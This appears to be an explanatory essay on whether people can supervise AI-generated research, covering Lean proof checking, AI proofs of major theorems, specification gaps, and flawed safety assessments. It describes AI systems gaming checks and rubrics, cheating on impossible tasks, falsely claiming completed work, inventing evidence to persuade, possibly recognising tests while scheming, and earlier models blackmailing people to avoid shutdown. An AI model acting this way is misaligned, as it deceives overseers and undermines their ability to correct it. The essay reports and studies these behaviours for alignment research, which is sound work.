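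A proof assistant's kernel can check a proof that it could not have found, whether the proof comes from a great mathematician, an AI system or a program that guesses at random. The programmer Adam Langley points out in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that once the statement is correct, it matters only that a proof exists, not what is in it.

People still have to trust the kernel, and in 2026 AI systems became good at finding bugs in it. In response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so a false proof would have to get past several programs with different code (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, and proved that its checking method is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. Some people worried that AI agents would exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof,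 but Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. A person first states the theorem in a separate, trusted file. The AI system then submits its proof, and a tool checks that it proves exactly that statement, that all the kernels accept it, and that it uses only permitted axioms. Without the limit on axioms, a system could add the theorem itself as an axiom and prove it in one line.

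Before AI systems could write long proofs, people were already using Lean to check work they didn't fully understand. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, had doubts about one of his own proofs, so a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean. The team made only minor corrections and, according to a presentation from Lean (2026), completed the work "without fully understanding the proof". This is direct evidence against premise 4.

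### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a formal proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a multi-year project to formalize a proof of the theorem. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he recounts that his computer ran out of memory when he tried to check Claude's proof, and that he succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

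Mathematicians already accepted Wiles's theorem, so the Riemann hypothesis is a harder test. The hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, written with Claude, of 17.4 million lines of Lean. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that every independent checker has accepted the proof, but nobody can yet explain why the argument works. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, says he does not understand the proof at all but is more confident in it than in any other he has encountered.

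An unaided reader would need far longer to check this proof than Alpöge and Claude took to find it. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 48,000 hours, or 24 working years, while Alpöge and Claude produced it in about six weeks. People can check it only because a program much simpler than Claude can do the checking for them.

Some of the AI proofs are short enough for people to study. One concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary space, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. A bounded linear operator is a well-behaved rule for moving the points of such a space. The invariant subspace problem is whether every such operator must keep the points of some smaller flat slice within that slice. In December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper in which Claude constructs an operator that has no such slice. The formal version of the proof has only 3,753 lines,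 and within days the mathematician Cătălin Badea had written a step-by-step explanation.

Experts also worked through a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions with vastly fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof using an unreleased Anthropic model. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford then wrote *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which organises the argument into four main steps. They used public AI models to help understand the proof, and accepted weaker numerical bounds to make the ideas clearer.

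An earlier attempt to prove the same conjecture shows what formal checking adds. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a proof in 2019, which Aaronson discussed in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. Keller and Klein withdrew the proof after Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma. A proof assistant's kernel would have rejected the proof at that lemma.

AI systems also produce proofs faster than people can study them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in one day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within 24 hours because of errors. None of the three came with Lean code. One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for much of her career. According to Aaronson's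 *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she found it so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help.

### Whether the statement says what people meant

Lean can confirm that a system has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement, so mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous.

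Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts payments by size, with a proof that it works. An engineer writes the requirement that, for every input, each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. The system submits a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list contains no number smaller than the one before it, so the program meets the requirement and the proof checker correctly accepts the proof, even though the program doesn't sort the payments.

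The engineer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. With that condition added, the only acceptable answer is 3, 5, 7. But a program could still meet the requirements and take a thousand years to run, or send the payment records to a stranger.

Real software proofs need equally careful reading. Engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the program. Langley, who cites this figure, expects language models to be very good at automating such proofs, but someone still has to read what each proof covers. For example, a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error, provided that it runs as a single thread and its input is below a set size. That guarantee is useful, but it does not cover larger inputs, multiple threads or other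 kinds of error.

An independent audit of the invariant subspace proof shows how people can check a statement. Per Enflo and Charles Read built similar operators in the 1980s on Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles. If Claude's theorem had been about Banach spaces, it would have been correct but not new. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) expanded every definition and confirmed that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces. The audit also removed the condition that the slice be closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary points. This made the statement false, and Lean rejected the proof.

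Such an audit can be a large project. The startup Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Just stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions for the exceptional groups. He considers the successful proof the best evidence that they are right. This makes sense for a complete list, since a wrong definition would probably leave a group out and make the theorem false. A successful proof would not have helped the engineer with the payments, whose mistake made the proof easier.

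Readers can also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. Buzzard found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

Even when a formal theorem matches the one on the page, its proof may differ from the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 when *x* is 0, although the original gives +1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the result, which confirmed that the theorem was true but did not reveal the error in the written proof.

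Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One bound in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires five. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the main theorem was proved in Lean, and they do not say that the paper is wrong. The mismatch matters to someone who wants to learn the method or reuse that bound, because the formal proof doesn't cover the bound as the paper states it.

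### Importance, novelty and credit

A proof checker cannot judge what a theorem means for its field. After a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was announced, a computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the theorem rules out only one kind of speed-up, which most experts already doubted, and has no effect on the best-known quantum algorithm for factoring numbers. He could correct the claim before he had understood the proof because he understood the conjecture and knew why he had posed it.

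The checker also can't tell whether a result is new. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them were already in earlier papers. A person needs to search the literature to find such earlier solutions, although an AI system could do much of the searching.

Credit for a proof depends on how people and AI systems found it, and the formal version does not record that. Novaknown reports Alpöge as saying that he guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis to "the right situation" and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Even Aaronson does not know how much of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof came from the startup's software and how much from Anthropic's model.

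People can make all of these judgements without being able to find the proof, but they need to know the field well. Training such people may become harder if AI systems solve the problems that students used to learn from.

### When checking costs as much as doing

Lean checks every line of a proof, but a human reviewer often has time to check only a sample. Suppose an AI system writes a 300-page safety analysis, and a reviewer checks 30 pages chosen at random. If 30 pages contain a serious error, the reviewer has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one of them. If only one page does, the chance falls to 10%, and the reviewer would have to check 285 pages to raise it to 95%. If the error is a contradiction between two pages, the chance that both are in the 30-page sample is about 1%.

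A reviewer may also have to invent the test. If a company says that its model never hides its mistakes, someone has to decide what counts as hiding, create situations in which the model would benefit from hiding a mistake, and rule out innocent explanations. The company needed to do much the same research to support its claim. Later reviewers can reuse a good test, so most of the work falls on the first reviewer, but a developer may also train the next model to pass it.

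Repeating an experiment usually takes as long as running it the first time. If a drug trial follows patients for five years, a second trial will take another five. However, the original researchers may have had many failures before they succeeded, and a checker doesn't need to repeat those. In Anthropic's August study, Claude tried about 150 methods for each fault, at half an hour of processor time per method, or about 75 hours per fault. Someone could rerun the winning method five times in two and a half hours, about a thirtieth of the processor time used in the search.

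Premise 4 is about ability as well as cost, and a check can cost as much as the original research while requiring less ability. For example, a careful technician can repeat an experiment that they could never have designed. Inventing a good test for a model that hides its mistakes requires more of the skill needed to do the research, so that example supports premise 4 better than the drug trial does.

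### The disagreement between Christiano and Wentworth

Paul Christiano has argued that evaluating research is generally much easier than producing it, including in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. He also writes there that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. But he expects people to get a lot of useful research from AI before then, partly because they can recognise good ideas that they did not have themselves.

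John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this confidence comes from a biased choice of examples. People think of passwords, equations and other problems in NP, which is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Checking is harder here because the checker has to handle any program, while the writer can choose a simple one.

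One reply is that the checker can refuse any program that is hard to check and ask for another. This works well if the writer is just careless. It is riskier if the writer is an AI system trained with rewards for getting past the checker, because the system may learn to submit programs that only look simple. A stronger reply is to require a formal proof that the program stops. The writer, who knows how the program works, then has to do the hard work of finding the proof, and the checker only has to run a proof-checking kernel. This is compatible with Turing's result, which rules out a method that works for all programs, because a supervisor can accept only programs that come with proofs.

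Wentworth's example of outsourced software is harder to answer. A customer asks a contractor for part of an app and receives a large amount of code. Formal verification could in principle show that the code does what the customer wants and has no security holes. But the customer would first have to write down exactly what they want, which Wentworth thinks can take at least as much work as writing the code. Many customers do not know what they want precisely enough to try.

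The proofs of 2026 weaken one part of this objection, because AI systems have made it much easier to produce a proof once the requirement exists. But the proofs don't make it easier to know what to require. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis precisely in 1859, and Lean's main library contained a reviewed definition of it before Claude's proof existed. Nobody has a comparable definition of an AI system that is safe to deploy.

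Wentworth also points out that manufacturers get right what buyers can easily check, such as whether a refrigerator is cold and fits in the kitchen. They have less reason to fix faults that buyers rarely notice, such as a chair that slowly causes back pain. Easy checks are still valuable, since buyers would be worse off if they couldn't tell whether a refrigerator worked. But if AI developers can check only some of the properties that matter, training will improve those, and a system could pass every check while remaining dangerous in a way nobody thought to specify.

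## Research conclusions that people cannot reliably judge

Many research questions have no proof checker or agreed test, so someone has to judge the answer, and a whole field can judge wrongly. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether, although there was little evidence for it. The best physicists of the time were among them, so even a supervisor with the ability described in premise 4 may misjudge some questions.

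Bowkis and colleagues, who use this example, expect something similar when AI systems do alignment research. They argue that even if the systems don't sabotage the work, the research could pass careful human review and lead everyone to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

### What a safety assessment involves

Suppose a company uses an AI system that can do alignment research to help determine whether a more capable successor is safe to use. The system and human researchers study the successor and combine their findings into what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the risk that the successor is scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the next system. A mistake in one assessment can therefore affect all the later ones.

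The company cannot measure this risk directly, because it would be reckless to put a powerful system in charge of a power grid to see whether it causes a blackout. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, measurements of the model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models, and then decide how far the results apply to real use. A model that answers honestly in 1,000 test conversations may be honest, or it may have recognised that they were tests. This problem is smaller for researchers who want to make a model better at programming, because they can have it write programs and check whether the programs work.

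Researchers also have to judge how much the findings are worth as a whole, and whether they have left out an important line of research. Tasks that seem clearly defined involve smaller judgements of this kind. An AI system that searches another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up each scenario and which results to report. Software can confirm that the search ran, but not that it looked for the right things.

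Bowkis and colleagues classify research whose conclusions people cannot reliably judge as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, on which reviewers tend to be wrong in the same direction. The evidence for this part of the argument comes mainly from the history of other sciences. A measurement of how often alignment researchers misjudge results would be more convincing.

### Why mistakes in AI research may be harder to catch

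Human researchers also make mistakes that their colleagues miss. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons, apart from the volume of research, to expect more of these mistakes when AI does the research. The most important is that training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the others.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score that an AI judge gives to a piece of work as a sum:

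score = true quality + bias + noise

Random errors in a judge's scores tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, but bias does not, whether the judge is a model or a person. If the judge prefers confident writing, a model can earn a higher score by sounding more confident, and training will reinforce this whether or not the work improves.

Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in a month's research. Reviewers catch all of the 80 obvious ones but only a tenth of the 20 subtle ones, so they find 82 and miss 18. Training then eliminates each kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it. The next month's work contains 18 mistakes, all subtle, and the reviewers find about two of them.

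The research has become much better, and slightly fewer mistakes get past the reviewers. But the reviewers used to find 82 mistakes and now find two, so they could easily conclude that the system hardly ever goes wrong. This is a fairly optimistic case, since it assumes that training only removes mistakes, and a model might learn new ones that make its work more appealing.

AI systems may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers don't look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a system that designs a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, the name reveals what the researchers are looking for. This mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it, but a model might also recognise a test from clues in the writing style that no person would think to check.

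Some arguments could be impossible for people to evaluate. Proof checkers have accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude released in November 2026, even though nobody can yet explain why it works. No program can check an argument that a model is safe in the same way. However, the idea that alignment research will need arguments that people cannot evaluate is a prediction, and nobody has yet produced a clear example.

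The evidence that current systems misreport their work is stronger. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and others in which GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed a task in 29% of samples. Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that AI systems oversell their work and fail to mention problems, mostly on larger, harder tasks. People caught all of these cases, so the cases show that the systems produce misleading work but not that reviewers would miss it.

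### Ten studies with one shared assumption

People can also judge every study correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion from all of them together. Suppose researchers run ten studies of a new model, which has a 0.9 chance of passing each one if it is safe and a 0.3 chance if it is unsafe. It passes all ten.

If the studies are independent, the probability of this result is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, for a safe model and 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0000059, for an unsafe one. The result is therefore about 59,000 times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. A company that began with even odds would now put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 1 in 59,000.

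But suppose that all ten studies assume the model cannot tell when someone is testing it, and that there is a 10% chance this is false. If it is false, even an unsafe model behaves well during tests and passes each study with probability 0.9. The chance that an unsafe model passes all ten is now:

0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.0349

A safe model still has a 0.349 chance of producing this result, so the result favours safety by only about 10 to 1. The company should estimate the chance that the model is unsafe at about 1 in 11.

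| Studies passed | Odds of safety if the studies are independent | Odds of safety with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 10 to 1 |

After the fifth study, more studies that depend on the same assumption hardly help, and no number of them can raise the odds above 10 to 1. Adding one study that does not depend on the assumption would raise the odds to 30 to 1. Testing the assumption itself could help even more. If researchers reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the odds would rise to about 100 to 1.

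The numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem using an example of ten papers that all rely on one theory of how a model acquires its character. They expect AI research to share more assumptions than human research does. Copies of one model have the same parameters and training data, while human teams differ in their training and habits. The reviewers may also share biases.

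Engineers who certify dangerous equipment already deal with evidence that isn't independent. One method is to draw a network showing which findings depend on which assumptions, then calculate the overall risk from it. This would help with the ten studies if someone had thought of the shared assumption and put a reasonable probability on it. A reviewer who puts the chance of a shared flaw at 0.1% instead of 10% gets odds of almost 1,000 to 1. Two experts who agree about every study could therefore give odds for the conclusion that differ a hundredfold, with no further data to settle the matter.

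A company could instead ask an AI system to pick out the few most important papers, so that people have fewer connections to consider. But people would then rely on the system's judgement of which papers matter, as Bowkis and colleagues point out.

### What training on approval does to a model

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on whether training for approval makes a model misleading, published as *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, with rewards designed to imitate human ratings. Then they paid people to judge the results, with a bonus for being right.

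The reviewers approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. In one of the story tests, they accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before its training and 65% afterwards. The trained model supported its wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. In the programming test, reviewers usually tried two or three simple inputs, and the model learned to write programs that worked on such inputs and failed on others.

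The reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a story that would take roughly 15 minutes to read, and ten minutes to judge a program. People with more time might have done much better.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found a more serious problem when they examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). During training, the software had cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The program that assigned rewards was never given the story, so it could reward answers only for sounding right.

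Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated one of the story experiments with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it stayed at about 50%. They did not repeat the other story experiment, the programming experiment or the tests with human reviewers, and they accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead. The original researchers replied that they left out information by design, because real reviewers often can't read everything.

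The corrected experiment suggests that approval is a reasonable training signal when the model can find the right answer and the judge can see the evidence. The original experiment is more relevant to questions that the judge cannot settle. But its model usually could not settle them either, so it could not have earned a better score through honest work. An AI research system might be able to find the truth when its reviewers cannot, and neither version tested that case.

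*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found similar effects. Training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured in the Marketplace benchmark. The increases were smaller on questions about politics, where paltering (misleading someone with true statements) rose by about 4%.

*RLHS* (2025) tested a possible remedy, collecting ratings after simulating how the advice turned out. In a study with human participants, a model trained this way was more useful than one trained on ordinary ratings. This could work well for advice on what to buy, where a simulation can show whether the product suited the buyer. Simulating the consequences of a mistaken safety assessment seems harder, because it would probably require already knowing how the assessed model would behave.

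In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues had small language models act as prosecutors in historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each model received a fixed list of evidence and argued for a conviction before an AI juror. Its reward was almost entirely the increase in the juror's stated probability of convicting, plus a little for using the right format.

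One of the models raised a sceptical juror's probability from a starting point of 10% by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 points afterwards. After training, it also invented more than six pieces of evidence per case, up from about one. The models became worse at identifying their own inventions as false, so some of the false claims were mistakes rather than lies. A check for signs of deliberate deception could miss these mistakes.

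However, the inventions became more obvious during training, which we would not expect if training left only mistakes that are hard to notice. The juror probably did too little to discourage them. A juror who punished obvious inventions might have pushed the models towards subtler ones, or towards honest arguments. Wei and colleagues found that logical appeals also tended to persuade the juror, and that guidance and penalties for misleading tactics could make the models more honest. These penalties depended on comparing each claim with the list of evidence, which is much easier than checking whether a researcher has interpreted an experiment correctly.

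People, like the machine juror in that study, are vulnerable to AI persuasion. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders with an incentive to succeed could steer people towards a particular answer to a question. In one analysis, Claude's odds of success were about 1.5 times higher than the humans' when the answer was right, and about 1.6 times higher when it was wrong. Mercier and Sperber's theory that people are fairly demanding judges of other people's arguments therefore offers limited reassurance about arguments from AI systems.

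### Correcting mistakes by iteration

Science has a good record despite the errors of individual scientists, because later work often exposes those errors. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the speed of light in different directions and found no sign of the Earth's motion through the aether. Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity made the aether unnecessary in 1905. Physicists didn't have to judge the aether theory perfectly at the start, because they could keep testing it until it failed.

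Bowkis and colleagues accept this account of physics, but they think iteration works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test conclusively. Correction can also be slow. Transformer describes a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that contained clear evidence of fraud but influenced the field for nearly 20 years. AI systems could base a great deal of research on a bad result in far less time.

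Their main objection is that a mistake in alignment could do too much damage for people to learn from it. Physicists who believed in the aether did no harm while they waited for a better experiment. If a company wrongly concludes that a very powerful model is safe, the first clear evidence against this could be an action by the model that people cannot reverse.

This objection is strongest for systems that could cause a catastrophe. Companies regularly learn from mistakes with weaker systems. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that earlier models would often blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added training data aimed at this sort of behaviour, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the measured rate was essentially zero. It is hard to know whether a method that worked on one model will work on a much more capable one. Companies can check this with each new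 model, as long as the increase in ability is small and a failure would still be survivable.

### Starting with research that people can test

Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, is more optimistic that people can evaluate alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In what he calls normal science, researchers must interpret their results, but they can test an interpretation by using it to predict what another experiment will find. In conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy, people can only think about a claim and argue over it.

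Carlsmith thinks people are good at evaluating normal science and much worse at evaluating conceptual research, where disagreements can last for centuries. He believes a lot of alignment research is normal science. For example, if researchers think they have found the part of a network that makes a model flatter its users, they can switch that part off and see whether the flattery stops.

Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first and using it to improve people's ability to judge the rest. Thousands of automated researchers could compare supervision methods, study how models behave in unfamiliar situations, and develop tools for examining models' internal workings. People could then judge a conclusion partly by the process that produced it. Most readers of a string theory textbook cannot check the physics, but they can find out whether competent physicists wrote it and were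 trying to get it right. Carlsmith acknowledges that whether an AI system is competent and trying to get things right is harder to know than whether a human colleague is.

He also expects commercial pressure to help. A company that wants AI to design drugs or plan business strategy needs to know whether the AI's answers are good, so many companies have a reason to improve evaluation methods. But those methods may arrive too late to help with alignment, and a bad business plan is usually less dangerous than a bad safety assessment.

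This reply is strong for individual experiments but weaker for the overall safety assessment. Carlsmith agrees that the assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different sorts of evidence into one estimate of risk. He does not expect this to require much new conceptual research for a system at about the level of the best human researchers, but Bowkis and colleagues think combining the evidence is one of the hardest parts. In the example of the ten studies, Carlsmith's automated researchers could run a thousand more studies, but the odds would stay at 10 to 1 unless one of the new studies tested or avoided the shared assumption.

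They might well do so, however. Whether a model can recognise a test is an empirical question, which researchers can study by looking for signs of recognition inside the model. Such progress can make a conceptual question testable, as Carlsmith says has already happened with some early ideas about AI deception. His plan therefore depends on researchers identifying the important assumptions while the systems are still weak enough for mistakes to be tolerable.

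### Building a researcher that people can trust

Leike plans to build a system that is only about as good as people at alignment research and let it continue that work. He adds that people would need to trust this system more than they trust themselves.

This avoids the problem of arguments beyond human understanding, at least at first. But human experts can misjudge even research they fully understand, and a system that is only as good as they are might share their assumptions and make the same mistakes faster. The decision to trust it would also depend on a separate safety assessment. According to Transformer, alignment researchers knew of no public test of whether a model is trustworthy enough for this work, and had not agreed on what "good enough" would mean.

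Leike says his team concentrated on fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 but made little progress, and does not really know why. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has answers for do not benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so methods that improve reasoning don't help with them.

He offers several ways around the problem. Researchers already have numerical measures for some alignment work, such as the performance gap recovered. Systems with poor research taste could try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. For other work, people could write a rubric (a list of criteria for good work), train a system to meet it, and revise the criteria whenever the system finds a way to cheat.

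Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show why the revision would be necessary. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. An AI judge marked which rubric criteria each answer met, and the model's reward was the weighted share of the criteria marked as met. Three stronger AI judges then checked the marks.

When a weak judge provided the training reward, the reward rose steadily, but the stronger judges found much less improvement. On the medical questions, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited, rising to 65% as training continued. The weak judge often accepted an answer that met only half of a criterion or was merely on topic. When a better judge provided the reward, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

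Even the better judge did not fully solve the problem. When strong judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the model from before the training. The trained model covered more of the listed points, but its answers were less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics did not penalise this enough. Mahmoud and colleagues used fixed rubrics, so they did not test the repeated revision that Leike proposes. Revision would probably have helped here, because the judges could see that the answers were worse. Revision would help less in a safety assessment if everyone involved had overlooked the same fault.

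Leike replies that decisions based on taste take up very little of his team's time, so automating everything else would still speed up research enormously. This is most convincing if the hard judgements are a small part of the work, but the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance. Someone could spend a year on experiments and an afternoon deciding whether the results make a model safe to deploy, and a wrong decision could undo the value of the year's work.

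### How much of the problem is a human limit

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared pieces of text and chose the one they preferred. The experimenter secretly swapped some of their choices, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. An AI judge might do better because it does not get tired or distracted.

Wu ran similar tests on 15 language models. The models detected almost every swap when they could see their earlier reasoning, but missed more than half without it. Nearly all gave in under explicit social pressure. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their better judge made about a seventh as many errors as their weaker one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same. Better AI judges therefore make fewer mistakes, but they may still make the same kinds of mistakes as weaker judges and the people whose writing and ratings they learned from.

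Some of these weaknesses fit premise 2. A person cannot keep track of the connections between 500 papers, and an AI system with a better memory might find a shared assumption that every human reviewer had missed. The system would then be helping people to supervise, and they could often recognise that it was right, because a hidden assumption can be easy to see once someone points it out.

But a better memory does not help when the evidence is missing. If all ten studies would have given the same results for a safe model and for an unsafe model that recognises tests, no judge, however intelligent, could use those results to tell the two apart. It would need a different experiment. This problem would remain even if humans did all the research, because there is no safe way to observe what matters.

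This makes the second conclusion partly true, but for a reason missing from the original argument. People may be unable to supervise some alignment research reliably, even when the AI system is no better at it than they are. The same problem weakens the case for leaving the judgement to a more capable system, which may have no better grounds for its answer.

Researchers could measure how often this happens by using questions that someone else has already answered. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects that are too recent for a model to have seen in training. The open-ended study in which Claude wrote two machine-learning papers came close to such a test, but the experts who rejected the papers had spent months on the same questions. To test supervision better, researchers could give Claude's papers to equally qualified experts who had never worked on those questions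 and see whether they also noticed the unjustified conclusions.

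## How well people review AI work in practice

Experts who could judge an AI system's research correctly still have to read it. AI systems at the companies that develop them now produce far more work than employees can read closely, and checking it is tedious enough that people stop paying attention. Human supervision could therefore fail well before AI systems produce work too difficult for people to understand.

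### How much work researchers delegate

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for each workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, including the time of helper agents that other agents start. Both figures count only running time, so they don't mean the agents did three times as much useful research as the people.

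The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 agent-workdays, or 45.6 hours, a day. A researcher who spent two hours a day checking this work would have about two and a half minutes for each hour of it. Some of those hours produce little to read, such as when an agent is waiting for a program to finish. But at the day's peak, more than two-thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running simultaneously, and nobody can closely follow four projects at once.

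People still often steer AI work. Over six months of 2026, OpenAI's researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

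AI agents seem to need less steering than they did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, up from 13% in March. Part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate. Researchers are also delegating some of the supervision. Between August and October, agents succeeded alone 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

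People can intervene in an AI agent's work without understanding it. One researcher might read the agent's code, find a flaw in its reasoning and explain how to fix it, while another might see an error message and type "try again". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the intervention rate counts both. The rate may fall because the agents have improved or because people have stopped checking their work.

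Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. An engineer who used to spend 45 minutes a day reading colleagues' code would need six hours a day to read eight times as much at the same speed. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

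Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the results. The estimate depends partly on Claude's own ratings. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can do everything this definition requires of them without understanding the work.

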